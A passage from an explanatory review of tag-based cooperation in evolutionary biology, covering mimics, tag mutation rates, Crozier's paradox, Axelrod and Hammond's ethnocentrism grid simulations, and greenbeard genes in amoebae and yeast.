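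The likely reason is that tight linkage makes helping depend on particular colours. If all helpers have red beards, red spreads at the expense of other colours, and red mimics then threaten all the helpers at once. With a loose link, the helping gene keeps turning up with other colours, including rare ones that no mimic yet has. A loose link also brings the gene for not helping into successful groups more quickly, but in a spatial population that damage stays local for a while, because a helper with a new colour has its own offspring as neighbours, and they usually share its colour and behaviour.

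Space is not essential, however. Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation by phenotypic similarity*, found a low threshold for a well-mixed population in which tag and strategy mutate independently. Each tag is a whole number. A child inherits its parent's number, but with probability v the number moves one step up, and with probability v one step down. With probability u, the child picks cooperation or defection at random. Cooperators help only those with exactly their own number.

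Because all members of a finite population share common ancestors, their tags stay in a cluster that wanders along the number line. The cluster's standard deviation is √(2Nv) for a population of size N. With N = 100 and v = 0.25, this is about seven steps, and two random agents have the same tag with probability 0.07.

Cooperators do well if their total payoff is larger than their share of the population would give them. Averaged over all the states of a population without selection, this becomes

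bg − cz > (b − c)h.

Here z is the probability that two random agents have the same tag, g is the probability that they have the same tag and the same strategy, and h is the probability that two agents have the same tag while a third has the same strategy as one of them. For large Nv and small Nu, the values are

z = 1/√(8Nv)

g = z(1 − Nu/2)

h = z[1 − Nu(2 + √3)/4].

Rearranging the condition gives b/c > (z − h)/(g − h). The numerator is zNu(2 + √3)/4 and the denominator is zNu√3/4, so

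b/c > 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.15.

When Nu = 0.1, two agents with the same tag have the same strategy 95 per cent of the time, but a third agent, chosen regardless of tag, matches the strategy of each only 90.7 per cent of the time. Agents with the same tag tend to have a more recent common ancestor, so there has been less time for either lineage to change strategy. This small difference in matching is enough to favour cooperators once the benefit of cooperation is slightly more than twice its cost.

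Antal and colleagues confirmed the calculation with simulations. When one offspring in every two generations picked a new strategy at random (u = 1/(2N)) and every offspring moved to a neighbouring tag, the threshold for large populations was 2.57. As in Traulsen and Nowak's model, the result holds for weak selection and means only that cooperators are more common than defectors on average.

### Is changing tags faster than strategies enough?

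Having a few new tags per generation matters as much as the ratio between the two rates, according to *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (Kroumi, 2026). In its model, tags have several independent features instead of one number, and cooperators help similar partners some of the time. The threshold falls with every extra feature and with sharper discrimination, so helping only exact matches is best for cooperation.

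For a tag with very many features and helpers that insist on an exact match, the threshold has a simple form. Let τ be the average number of offspring per generation with a changed tag, and σ the number that pick a strategy at random. Then b/c must exceed

[4τ² + (8σ + 6)τ + 4σ² + 8σ + 3] / [4τ(τ + σ + 1)].

| Changed tags per generation (τ) | Hardly any random strategies (σ near 0) | One per generation (σ = 1) | Ten per generation (σ = 10) |
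|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 76 | 188 | 1,099 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 111 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 2.1 |

Hales and Edmonds's rule that tags must change faster than strategies is sound but incomplete, because the absolute rates also matter. In three populations where tags change ten times as often as agents pick strategies, the threshold is 76 with τ = 0.01 and σ = 0.001, 1.7 with τ = 1 and σ = 0.1, and 1.16 with τ = 10 and σ = 1. If new tags are very rare, nearly everyone has the same one and cooperators cannot avoid the mimics among them.

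The threshold of 201 also depends heavily on the assumption of one contest at a time. In a population of 100 with ten tag bits and a mutation rate of 0.001 per bit, about one offspring per generation has a new tag. Only half of the random picks change the strategy, so the matching value of σ is 0.2, and the formula gives a threshold of about 1.9. The models update their populations and arrange their tags differently, so the comparison is rough, but the thresholds differ by a factor of about a hundred. When several tags coexist, a defector can drift to a rare tag and one of its descendants can later become a cooperator there, whereas Traulsen and Nowak's calculation requires both changes in the same step. Their conclusion that genetic tags support cooperation only if one gene encodes both traits is therefore too strong for populations with a steady supply of new tags.

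Faster change eventually stops helping if the number of possible tags is limited. With a single numerical feature, the threshold never falls below Antal and colleagues' 2.15, because two lineages whose numbers have diverged can easily reach the same number again. With two or more unbounded features, the threshold approaches 1 as tags change faster.

Kroumi (2026), in *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces*, found that when tags have a fixed number of values per feature, as colour morphs do, the threshold becomes infinitely high both when tags hardly ever change and when they change extremely fast. An intermediate rate is therefore best. Very fast change scatters every family across all the available tags, so a shared tag no longer indicates shared descent.

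### Tags that are hard to guess

Cooperators can also gain time by making their tag harder to find. In Wu and colleagues' own model, agents can display any number of features from a common set, at a cost θ for each. The more features two agents have in common, the more likely they are to interact. When θ was very small, defectors were more common than cooperators, and the most successful defectors displayed many features. At θ = 0.1, cooperators and defectors were about equally common. At higher costs, cooperators that displayed very few features prevailed.

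Defectors pay more than cooperators here, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a cost shared by all bearers gives helpers no protection. If there are 20 features and a group of cooperators all display the same one, each pays θ. A defector that doesn't know which feature they use must display all 20 to be sure of including it, and pays 20θ. The difference, 19θ, is its k in the illustrative model. Wu and colleagues describe the few features displayed as secret handshakes that defectors find hard to discover.

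This kind of secrecy works only against strangers. In their model, a mutant offspring receives a new random selection of features along with its strategy. The usual mimic, a child that stops helping but keeps its parent's exact features, therefore arises only by coincidence. Cooperators would find it much harder to hide their features from offspring that inherited them.

### Crozier's paradox

All these escapes need a supply of different tags, and selection on helping tends to destroy it. Suppose 90 per cent of a population have a blue tag, 10 per cent have an orange one, and everyone gives to partners with the same tag. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, a blue agent averages 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and an orange agent 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Blue takes over, and the tag no longer distinguishes anyone. The biologist Ross Crozier saw this as a reason why animals should not be able to rely on genetic tags to recognise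 their relatives, since recognition removes the variation it depends on. This problem is known as Crozier's paradox. The same advantage of having a common tag let one cluster dominate in the 2001 simulation, where random mutation kept supplying new tags.

Crozier's original argument did not include mimics. Alan Grafen proposed that they might solve the problem, since a common tag is a poor sign of kinship. Suppose a quarter of an agent's encounters are with relatives that inherited its tag, and the rest are with unrelated agents. Relatives then make up 40 per cent of matching partners if half the population has the tag, and 97 per cent if 1 per cent has it. Helpers with a common tag mostly help non-relatives, so mimics can invade, while helpers with a rare tag mostly help each other. But François Rousset and Denis Roze showed mathematically that this advantage of rare tags is usually smaller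 than the advantage common tags get from being recognised more often. Recombination also keeps breaking the association between rare tags and helping.

Scott, Grafen and West (2022), in *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, traced the difficulty to an assumption shared by earlier models, that an agent lost its chance to help anybody if it met a partner with a different tag. Many animals can look for another partner. In the new model, an agent with a mismatched partner moves on to another random member of its group with probability α, and otherwise stops looking.

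If a share p of the group has the agent's tag, the chance that the search ends with a match is

p + α(1 − p)p + α²(1 − p)²p + … = p/[1 − α(1 − p)].

| Share of the group with the tag (p) | α = 0 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 53% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 100% |

At α = 0, bearers of the most common tag in the table find a match 50 times as often as bearers of the rarest. At α = 1, everyone finds a match, so Crozier's advantage for common tags disappears and Grafen's advantage for rare tags decides the outcome, even if it is weak.

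Scott and colleagues simulated groups of 30 with up to 100 tags, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. Agents could stop helping through mutation, but tags did not mutate, so any lasting tag diversity had to come from selection. When search was free and unlimited, tags stayed diverse wherever kin selection favoured helping only those with a matching tag. In a run with two tags, the rare one first gained extra helpers and became more common. As it spread, it lost those extra helpers, and the two tags became equally successful.

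Diverse tags do not remove the need for relatives nearby. Helping by tag is favoured in the model only if

R_tag × b − c − (b − c) × R_comp > 0,

where R_tag is relatedness to partners with the same tag and R_comp is relatedness to the individuals that the extra offspring displace. With b = 0.3, c = 0.1 and R_comp = 0.1, R_tag must exceed 0.4. Hamilton's requirement is even stricter here than in its simple form, where r > c/b would be satisfied at a third, because helping a neighbour's offspring to survive partly crowds out one's own kin.

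Genetic recognition can remain stable even when searching for partners greatly reduces fitness. In one case (α = 0.999, with each new search reducing fitness by 0.0009), an agent with a very rare tag and few relatives in its group would lose about 0.9 by searching, nine times what it would lose by helping. Genetic recognition still remained stable in over half of the conditions under which kin selection favoured it. Having too few encounters does more harm, because agents with rare tags then receive no help. Scott and colleagues expect α to be high in many birds and mammals that breed cooperatively, but think it could be lower in bacteria, which are less able to move around and choose partners. Their equations ignore chance differences between groups, although simulations of finite populations gave broadly similar results.

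Crozier suggested that something other than helping might preserve tag diversity, for example if recognition used immune genes whose rare variants resist parasites better. *Host–parasite coevolution and the stability of genetic kin recognition* found this mechanism of limited importance. It requires parasites that adapt quickly and do considerable harm, and it can leave hosts more susceptible to them. *Crozier's paradox and kin recognition* also favours repeated encounters as the only known solution that does not need restrictive assumptions.

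This solution still does not address mimics that copy tags from others. In Scott and colleagues' model, individuals can get a tag only from their parents, so a rare tag stays reliable as long as its bearers' descendants keep helping. An outsider that could copy any tag would benefit from copying a rare one, because its bearers are the most likely to help and keep searching until they find someone who displays it.

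## Why do agents that favour their own tag win when offspring stay nearby?

In most of the models so far, agents met partners from the whole population. But many animals and plants settle close to where they were born, which biologists call limited dispersal, so their neighbours are often relatives. Likewise, a mimic whose offspring settle next to it soon has other mimics for neighbours.

Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004), in *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags*, combined tags with limited dispersal. They put 2,000 agents on a grid of 50 × 50 cells whose opposite edges join, so every cell has four neighbours. Each agent inherits one of four tags and two rules, one for neighbours that share its tag and one for neighbours that don't. The two rules allow four strategies, listed here under the names that later work uses.

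| Strategy | Towards its own tag | Towards other tags |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Helps | Refuses |
| Humanitarian | Helps | Helps |
| Selfish | Refuses | Refuses |
| Traitorous | Refuses | Helps |

In this simulation, unlike the 2001 one, an agent can refuse to help its own copies. A selfish or traitorous agent is a mimic when its neighbours are helpers with the same tag.

In each period, every agent starts with a 0.12 chance of reproducing. Each donation to a neighbour lowers that chance by 0.01, and each donation received raises it by 0.03. Offspring inherit their parent's traits, and each trait has a 0.001 chance of mutating. Random deaths then bring the population back to 2,000, and the surviving offspring move into the empty cells closest to their parents, starting with the cells of parents that have died.

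At the end of 2,000 periods, 76.6 per cent of agents were ethnocentric and the donation rate was 91.0 per cent. The rate was 0.1 per cent when offspring landed in random cells, and below 1 per cent when agents met random partners. Limited dispersal was not enough by itself. When Axelrod and colleagues made all the tags look alike, the rate was 15.6 per cent.

The result held under most changes of setting. Halving or doubling the number of tags, the mutation rate, the width of the grid or the length of the run left at least 63 per cent of agents ethnocentric. Among these changes, the donation rate fell furthest on the largest grid, to 67.5 per cent. With 10 per cent of the cells empty instead of 20, offspring had to settle further from their parents, and the donation rate fell to 60.0 per cent. Agents that misread a neighbour's tag one time in ten still donated in more than three quarters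 of encounters.

### Relatedness on either side of a border

To explain these results, Axelrod and colleagues extended Hamilton's rule to two helping genes, one for each kind of neighbour. The expected change in the share of agents that help their own tag, ΔA₁, follows

k × ΔA₁ = V₁(r₁₁b − c) + V₀β(r₁₀b − c).

V₁ is the variation among agents in helping their own tag, weighted by how many same-tag neighbours they have. V₀ is the same quantity for other tags, and k is 1 plus the average chance of reproducing. r₁₁ measures how much more often same-tag neighbours share the gene for helping their own tag than random members of the population do. It is 0 if they match no more often than chance and 1 if they always match. The second term covers side effects through the other helping gene and was negligible. In that term, β measures the association between the two genes.

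Helping one's own tag therefore spreads if r₁₁b > c. The equation for helping other tags uses a different relatedness, r₀₀, and refusing to help them spreads if r₀₀b < c. With b = 0.03 and c = 0.01, the threshold relatedness is one third in both cases.

Both values started at zero because the first agents were random. After 25 generations, r₁₁ was 0.626 and r₀₀ was still near zero, so a donation to a same-tag neighbour gave the gene responsible a net benefit of 0.626 × 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.0088. After 2,000 generations, r₁₁ had fallen to 0.328, just under one third, and r₀₀ was −0.047.

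Axelrod and colleagues attribute the fall to the growth of same-tag regions. Agents deep inside a region receive the most help and have the most offspring, but there are few empty cells nearby, so the offspring settle further away. Neighbours in a large region are therefore less closely related than neighbours in a small one. As helpers succeed, selection for helping weakens, so not every agent comes to help others with its tag.

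### The ethnocentrism model

The grid simulation grew out of a model of human group bias in *The Evolution of Ethnocentric Behavior* (Axelrod and Hammond, 2003). That model has the same four tags, four strategies, costs and benefits, but its grid starts empty. Each cycle has four stages.

1. Immigration: one agent with random traits arrives in a random empty cell.
2. Interaction: every agent's chance of reproducing returns to 0.12, and each pair of neighbours plays one round. Both decide at the same time whether to help.
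3. Reproduction: agents take turns in random order. Each has its current chance of placing one offspring in an adjacent empty cell, and cannot reproduce if there is none. Each inherited trait mutates with probability 0.005.
4. Death: every agent dies with probability 0.1.

In the 2006 version of the model, the population averaged 75 per cent ethnocentric, 15 per cent humanitarian, 8 per cent selfish and 2 per cent traitorous over the last 100 of 2,000 cycles. Immigration alone, with random traits, would produce 25 per cent of each.

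In the 2003 paper, agents donated in 74.2 per cent of encounters. They met their own tag in 79 per cent of encounters and donated in 90 per cent of those, compared with 16 per cent of encounters with other tags. Doubling the cost of helping reduced the donation rate to 56.1 per cent. This was the lowest rate in a series of tests that also halved and doubled the number of tags, mutation, immigration, grid size and run length. When Axelrod and Hammond started with a grid full of agents that were not ethnocentric, the outcome was almost the same, so ethnocentrism can spread even when it starts out rare.

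### How the grid contains mimics

New mimics keep appearing, mostly by mutation. A full grid has about 1,580 agents, and a tenth of them die in each cycle, which makes room for about 158 births. Roughly nine in ten of the parents help their own tag, and 0.5 per cent of their offspring lose that habit by mutation, so mutation produces about 0.7 mimics per cycle. Immigration adds far fewer, because only one immigrant in eight both refuses to help its own tag and carries the same tag as a given neighbour.

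A mimic does well at first. With four helpers around it, its chance of reproducing is 0.12 + 4 × 0.03 = 0.24, while a helper surrounded by other helpers has a chance of 0.12 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.20. But the mimic's offspring can settle only in adjacent cells, and they don't help each other. Each time a mimic replaces a helper, the chance of reproducing falls by 0.03 for every mimic next to that cell.

The table works this out for several arrangements, assuming that all neighbouring cells are full. The last column doubles the cost of helping.

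| Arrangement | Selfish agent | Helper next to it, cost 0.01 | Helper next to it, cost 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mimic among helpers | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Mimics and helpers along a diagonal line | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Mimics and helpers along a straight line | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Selfish agents with another tag, straight line | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

At the standard cost, mimics do better than helpers when they are scattered or when the boundary between the two is ragged, but worse when a solid block of mimics faces a solid block of helpers. The gap is wider behind a straight boundary, where mimics surrounded by mimics get 0.12 and helpers surrounded by helpers get 0.20. Mimics can spread into a region of helpers, but a large, compact patch of mimics will tend to lose ground.

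Axelrod and Hammond emphasise a different check on selfish agents, the ethnocentric agents with other tags. Where the two groups meet, neither donates to the other, but the ethnocentric agents still receive help from neighbours with their own tag. This gives them a higher chance of reproducing (0.18 against 0.12), so they take over the cells that fall empty. Blue ethnocentric agents can therefore easily invade a region full of red mimics, which get no help from the newcomers.

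At the standard cost, crowding seems to be enough for cooperators to outnumber selfish agents, even when tags play no role. In later runs with only humanitarian and selfish agents, tags could not affect behaviour, and a full grid held on average 1,517 humanitarians and 143 selfish agents. Ethnocentric agents did about as well against selfish ones, averaging 1,414 to 157.

Rival tags matter more when the cost of helping is high. At a cost of 0.02, mimics do better than helpers even along a straight boundary, while ethnocentric agents still do better than selfish agents with a different tag. At this cost, Axelrod and Hammond found a donation rate of 56.1 per cent with four tags and 14.0 per cent when every agent had the same tag.

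### Why humanitarians lose

Humanitarians and ethnocentric agents both help agents with their own tag and differ only in how they treat outsiders. There are two competing explanations for why ethnocentric agents do better. One is that they suppress free riders more effectively, because they give nothing to selfish agents across a border. The other is that they exploit humanitarians directly. Along a straight border between two tags, an ethnocentric agent receives a donation from the humanitarian opposite and gives none, so its chance of reproducing is 0.21 and the humanitarian's is 0.17.

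Researchers who reran the model in 50 separate worlds and counted the strategies in every cycle found that the timing fits direct exploitation. During the first 300 cycles or so, regions are small and most encounters are with close relatives, so agents lose little by being generous to outsiders. Humanitarians led early in 16 worlds, ethnocentric agents led early in another 16, and neither had a clear lead in the remaining 18. Which strategy led early depended largely on which immigrants happened to arrive first. If all immigrants in the first 20 cycles were humanitarian, humanitarians usually led early, but the same change made a hundred cycles later had almost no effect.

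The grid fills up at around cycle 300. Encounters between agents with different tags then level off at just under 20 per cent of the total, and ethnocentric agents pull ahead in every world.

The same researchers ran the model with every possible subset of the four strategies. The table shows the average number of agents with each strategy at the end of some of these runs.

| Strategies allowed | Ethnocentric | Humanitarian | Selfish | Traitorous |
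|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1,183 | 229 | 123 | 47 |
| All but ethnocentric | – | 1,368 | 115 | 150 |
| All but humanitarian | 1,395 | – | 139 | 32 |
| Ethnocentric and humanitarian | 1,369 | 257 | – | – |
| Humanitarian only | – | 1,707 | – | – |
| Ethnocentric only | 1,615 | – | – | – |
| Selfish only | – | – | 659 | – |

Humanitarians dominate even when free riders are present, as long as ethnocentric agents are absent, which suggests that they are not bad at suppressing free riders. They lose badly to ethnocentric agents even when there are no free riders. Traitorous agents also do better without ethnocentric neighbours, who take their help and return none.

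A regression in the same study also supported this conclusion. The numbers of ethnocentric and humanitarian agents moved in opposite directions, and the number of selfish agents explained none of the link. This evidence is weaker because once the grid is full, one strategy can hardly gain agents unless another loses them, so some negative relation would appear whatever the cause.

Humanitarians never disappear entirely. Deep inside a region with one tag, they meet no outsiders and score the same as ethnocentric agents, so they can persist there while ethnocentric agents hold the border. Tolerant agents persist in much the same way in the grid version of the two-tag model.

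### What does the tag add?

In all the grid models, tags cannot support helping without limited dispersal. Hammond and Axelrod also found that tags and limited dispersal together support helping over a much wider range of conditions than limited dispersal alone. Adding tags to limited dispersal raises the donation rate in some of the models but not in others.

| Model and cost of helping | Tags and limited dispersal (%) | Limited dispersal, no visible tags (%) | Tags, offspring placed at random (%) | Tags, random partners (%) |
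|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 model, cost 0.01 | 91.0 | 15.6 | 0.1 | below 1 |
| Ethnocentrism model, cost 0.01 | 74.2 | about 80 | 4.7 | 21.5 |
| Ethnocentrism model, cost 0.02 | 56.1 | 14.0 | – | – |

In the ethnocentrism model, at the standard cost of helping, agents help each other slightly more if they can't tell the tags apart. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, also found more cooperation when he removed groups from the model, and concluded that this breaks the link between ethnocentrism and cooperation. He added that the original findings are sensitive to the model's geographical assumptions. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) had earlier tested the model with offspring placed at random. They argued that cooperation arises because children live close to their parents, and that tags can help to maintain it.

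Weak selection partly explains why the figure for random partners was as high as 21.5 per cent. In that run, each agent chose one partner per cycle instead of meeting up to four neighbours, so payoffs had little influence on who reproduced. In the reimplementation, without tags or geography, 12 per cent of agents were cooperative with one encounter per cycle and 3.4 per cent with four. Immigration and mutation also keep adding new helpers, whether or not helping is advantageous.

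Tags probably help much more in the 2004 model than in the closely related ethnocentrism model because of where offspring settle. In the ethnocentrism model, offspring can only settle next to a parent, which keeps neighbours closely related. In the 2004 model, they may settle several cells away if nothing closer is free, so neighbours are less closely related on average. Helping every neighbour then brings no net benefit, but helping a selected group of them still does.

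Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of an agent's neighbours share its tag and have a relatedness of 0.45 to it, while the rest have other tags and a relatedness of 0. Its average relatedness to its neighbours is then 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. An agent that cannot see tags should help everyone if c/b is below 0.36 and nobody if it is higher. An agent that can see tags should help only neighbours with its own tag, and only if c/b is below 0.45.

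| Cost–benefit ratio (c/b) | Donation rate without tags | Donation rate with tags |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.36 to 0.45 | 0% | 80% |
| Above 0.45 | 0% | 0% |

When the cost of helping is low, neighbours are related closely enough for indiscriminate help to be worthwhile, and agents use the tag to refuse a fifth of their neighbours. When the cost is higher, the tag lets them help the neighbours related closely enough to justify it. García, van Veelen and Traulsen (2014) found that tags can also serve to withhold help, as in the low-cost case. Relatedness is fixed in this example but not in the simulations. The pattern still resembles the ethnocentrism model's results, in which tags lower the donation rate a little at the standard cost and raise it fourfold at twice that cost.

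The sizes of the cost and benefit matter as well as their ratio. Some of the runs with restricted sets of strategies used b = 0.015 and c = 0.01, the same ratio as b = 0.03 and c = 0.02. Selfish agents did better than before in these runs but did not come to dominate where humanitarians were allowed. All the gains and losses were half as large relative to the basic 0.12 chance of reproducing, so a mimic's lead over the helpers next to it was smaller.

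Two agents with different tags also do worse when they withhold help from each other. Two humanitarians facing each other across a border each have a 0.20 chance of reproducing, compared with 0.18 for two ethnocentric agents. This fits the totals in the restricted runs, where a grid with only humanitarians supported 1,707 agents and one with only ethnocentric agents supported 1,615. The border resembles a prisoner's dilemma between tags, in which ethnocentric agents gain from humanitarian neighbours until no humanitarians are left.

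### Is the tag a family name?

The reimplementation that produced the 80 per cent figure also traced every agent back to the immigrant that founded its line. In its runs, 89 per cent of neighbours with the same tag had the same founder, and 95 per cent of neighbours with the same founder had the same tag. An agent that helps every neighbour gives 75 per cent of its donations to relatives, meaning agents with the same founder. An ethnocentric agent gives 89 per cent of its donations to relatives and almost never refuses to help one.

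Tags are fairly reliable signs of relatedness on this grid, although Axelrod and colleagues describe them as weak and potentially deceptive. According to the reimplementation, the model shows a simple form of kin selection, and the word "ethnocentrism" is misleading. Three of its tests support this conclusion.

First he made the tag a less reliable sign of descent by letting it mutate more often than the strategies did. Ethnocentric agents fell behind humanitarians once 30 per cent of offspring had a new tag. Ethnocentrism therefore depends on offspring inheriting their parents' tags, although it can withstand a fairly high rate of tag mutation.

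He then added agents that recognised descent directly and helped only those with the same founder. These agents made up 76.2 per cent of the population, and the ethnocentric agents made up 16.4 per cent. When he increased the number of tags, unrelated agents were less likely to share one, so a shared tag was a better sign of common descent. The gap narrowed, and with 36 tags it was below ten percentage points.

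He also removed the grid, so that agents met random partners. Under the standard settings, agents that recognised descent made up 39.3 per cent of the population and those that helped nobody made up 36.2 per cent. Lower birth and death rates, which gave each agent more encounters in its lifetime, raised the share that recognised descent to 63.5 per cent. Accurate recognition of relatives can therefore sustain helping without limited dispersal, but four crude tags cannot.

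Calling the result kin selection does not make it wrong, and Axelrod and colleagues presented their own version as kin selection in their title. The criticism applies to the claim that the ethnocentrism model explains bias towards a large group of mostly unrelated people. It also matters for mimics, because even perfect recognition of descent does not expose a selfish agent that shares a founder with its neighbours. In the runs with direct recognition, such an agent still receives their help, so crowding has to contain these mimics.

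The advantage of ethnocentric agents also depends on having few neighbours. They did best with six neighbours each, when they made up 77 per cent of the population, and tied with selfish agents at sixteen. Rewiring a few links to distant agents, as in a social network where most but not all friends live nearby, extended their advantage to about twenty neighbours.

### Holes in the grid

Real habitats have areas where nobody can settle. Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025), in *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*, made 30 per cent of the cells on a 100 × 100 grid permanently uninhabitable and varied how those cells were arranged. They measured clustering by the probability that a neighbour of an uninhabitable cell is also uninhabitable. At 0.1 the uninhabitable cells are scattered, and at 0.8 they form large islands.

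Their agents use the same four strategies but play the snowdrift game. Two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift both get home if either shovels. If both shovel, each earns b − c/2. If only one does, the shoveller earns b − c and the other driver earns b. If neither does, both earn nothing. A lone helper still gains something, whereas in the donation game it has a net loss. After each round, every agent copies the strategy of its most successful neighbour instead of reproducing.

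With two tags and scattered holes, ethnocentric agents were the most common type at almost every cost level. Humanitarians survived beside them only when the cost ratio, c/(2b − c), was below 0.5. With clustered holes, humanitarians almost vanished as soon as helping had any cost, and selfish agents took over when the ratio passed 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues report that with more tags, low costs and holes that were scattered or moderately clustered, ethnocentric agents became much rarer and humanitarians prevailed, even when other strategies had a better start. By contrast, doubling the tags from four to eight in the 2003 ethnocentrism model left 79 per cent of agents ethnocentric. The two models differ in the game, the holes and the way strategies spread, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences matters.

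These simulations are also a poor test of whether mimics can be contained. In the snowdrift game, an agent surrounded by refusers does better by helping, so selfish agents do not undermine helpers as they do in the donation game. It is still an open question whether scattered holes would protect humanitarians in the donation game.

### What follows for human ethnocentrism

Axelrod and Hammond define ethnocentric behaviour as helping one's own group and not others, and they present their model as proof that it can arise without memory, reputation, leadership or complicated thought. The simulations support this claim, but they do not show that human ethnocentrism arose this way, because many different processes could produce the same pattern. Axelrod and Hammond also leave open whether children acquire the tag and the strategy through genes, culture or both.

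The model also doesn't include hostility to outsiders. Agents can refuse to help, which doesn't reduce their own chance of reproducing, but they cannot attack. Axelrod and Hammond cite evidence that in-group favouritism and hostility to out-groups are different processes and appear to be uncorrelated across studies. A model of in-group favouritism is therefore no evidence that hostility to out-groups is natural or inevitable. Ethnocentrism's success on the grid also doesn't make it good for the population, since a world of humanitarians supports more agents.

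It is unclear how closely the model's geography resembles human life. Defenders of the model point out that early human groups moved less than modern ones, and that people still make friends mainly with those who live nearby. But closeness matters in the model because neighbours are usually copies of the same ancestor, which is not true of neighbours in a modern town. Laboratory subjects also favour members of groups that an experimenter has just invented, which shared descent cannot explain.

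Culture might make neighbours resemble each other even when they aren't related. If people copy successful neighbours, those who live near each other will come to behave alike, and favouring one's own tag could still win as it does on the grid. This requires people to copy the tag and the helping together. Someone who picks up the local accent without the local generosity becomes a mimic by copying, which can't happen in the ethnocentrism model because agents keep the tag they were born with.

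The containment of mimics looks less secure once outsiders can change their tags. Suppose selfish agents meet ethnocentric agents with a different tag along a straight border, and the selfish agents at the border adopt the ethnocentric agents' tag. At the standard cost, the mimics' chance of reproducing rises from 0.12 to 0.15 and that of the helpers they face falls from 0.18 to 0.17, so the helpers keep their lead. At twice the cost, the helpers' chance falls from 0.15 to 0.13 while the mimics' again rises to 0.15, and the mimics begin to gain ground.

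## Which real tags have resisted imitation?

In a simulation, the modeller decides how easily an agent can copy another's tag. Real tags are physical traits, such as proteins, smells or ways of speaking, and some are hard to display without also helping others. The best-studied tags of this kind are proteins that make microbes stick together.

### When the tag does the helping

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as single cells while it has food. When the food runs out, thousands of cells gather into one body. About 80 per cent become spores, and the other 20 per cent die while forming a stalk that helps the spores disperse. In donation game terms, the stalk cells lose c and the spores gain b.

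The amoeba's csaA gene produces a surface protein that binds to copies of itself on other cells. In *Single-gene greenbeard effects in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum*, Queller, Ponte and colleagues mixed ordinary cells with cells whose csaA gene was disabled, and found that the ordinary cells were more altruistic. But on soil, few cells without the protein reach the structure of stalk and spores, so few survive the famine, according to Smukalla, Caldara and colleagues (2008) in *FLO1 Is a Variable Green Beard Gene that Drives Biofilm-like Cooperation*. Cells that cannot grip their neighbours tend to drop out before the group forms. The same protein marks a cell, detects the marker on others and pulls them into the group.

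The penalty for lacking the protein depends on the environment. *Detection of subtle phenotypes* (Ponte, Bracco and colleagues, 1998) found that cells without it aggregate normally and complete their development under the usual laboratory conditions.

A cell without csaA has lost both the tag and the helping behavior, so it is not a mimic. A mimic would keep the protein but avoid becoming stalk, as mutants lacking a different gene, fbxA, do. These mutants cannot form spores alone, but in mixtures they form many, while their partners form fewer. csaA hardly varies within the species, so cells cannot use it to distinguish one family from another.

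Brewer's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, has a comparable gene, FLO1. Its protein binds mannose, a sugar in the walls of other yeast cells, and thousands of cells form a clump in which the outer ones shield the inner ones. Smukalla and colleagues switched the gene on in a laboratory strain that does not normally clump. Clumped cells survived ethanol twice as well as single cells, and hydrogen peroxide and an antifungal drug more than a hundred times as well. Producing the protein lowered fitness by about 3 per cent even when the researchers kept the cells from clumping. Clumping itself slowed growth more than fourfold, probably because little food or oxygen reaches the inside.

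Every yeast cell has mannose in its wall, so a cell without the FLO1 protein can still stick to one that has it. But two producers hold together more tightly because each binds the other. Smukalla and colleagues mixed equal numbers of producers and non-producers and let them grow for 16 hours. By then the faster-growing non-producers outnumbered the producers about six to one. Most of the non-producers floated outside the clumps, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the producers. The non-producers that did get in made up almost all of the outermost layer, where they shielded the producers. When the researchers repeatedly treated such mixtures with the antifungal drug, the producers' share rose each time.

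Cells clump according to this gene, not ancestry. *Saccharomyces paradoxus*, a related species, has no FLO1 gene and doesn't clump. When researchers gave it the gene, it formed joint clumps with *S. cerevisiae* producers in equal proportions. These clumps excluded most *S. cerevisiae* cells that lacked the protein, although those cells were far more closely related to the *S. cerevisiae* producers.

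Fission yeast, which split from the brewer's yeast lineage more than 300 million years ago, evolved a similar system independently. In *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, Wu and Han (2026) studied its gene gsf2, whose protein binds a different sugar, galactose. They mixed producers and non-producers at a ratio of 100 to 1. The non-producers' share stayed near 1 per cent in normal conditions and fell when they added acetic acid, which clumping protects against. Wu and Han argue that mimics would be difficult to evolve here, because a single gene supplies the marker, its recognition and the help. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test mimics, because the non-producers lacked the whole gene and therefore the tag.

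A more likely mimic would make a weak version of the protein that takes fewer resources to make, a possibility Sam Brown and Angus Buckling raised for FLO1 in 2008. The gene contains a repeated stretch of DNA whose length changes at least a hundred times as often as ordinary mutations occur. Versions with fewer repeats generally make cells clump more weakly, so potential mimics must keep appearing.

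Wu and Han came closest to a test by comparing two versions of gsf2. Cells with the weaker-clumping version also survived acid less well, and their share of the clumps shrank when the two types were mixed equally. Cells with a looser grip on their neighbors are also held less firmly. But two versions are too few to rule out a protein that takes fewer resources to make and still grips just well enough.

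### An amoeba with many beard colours

FLO1 and csaA mainly separate cells with a working protein from cells without one, whereas two amoeba genes, tgrB1 and tgrC1, can separate one strain from another. Each gene produces a surface protein, and TgrC1 on one cell binds to TgrB1 on the next. The genes lie so close together that they behave as a single unit, the Tgr locus.

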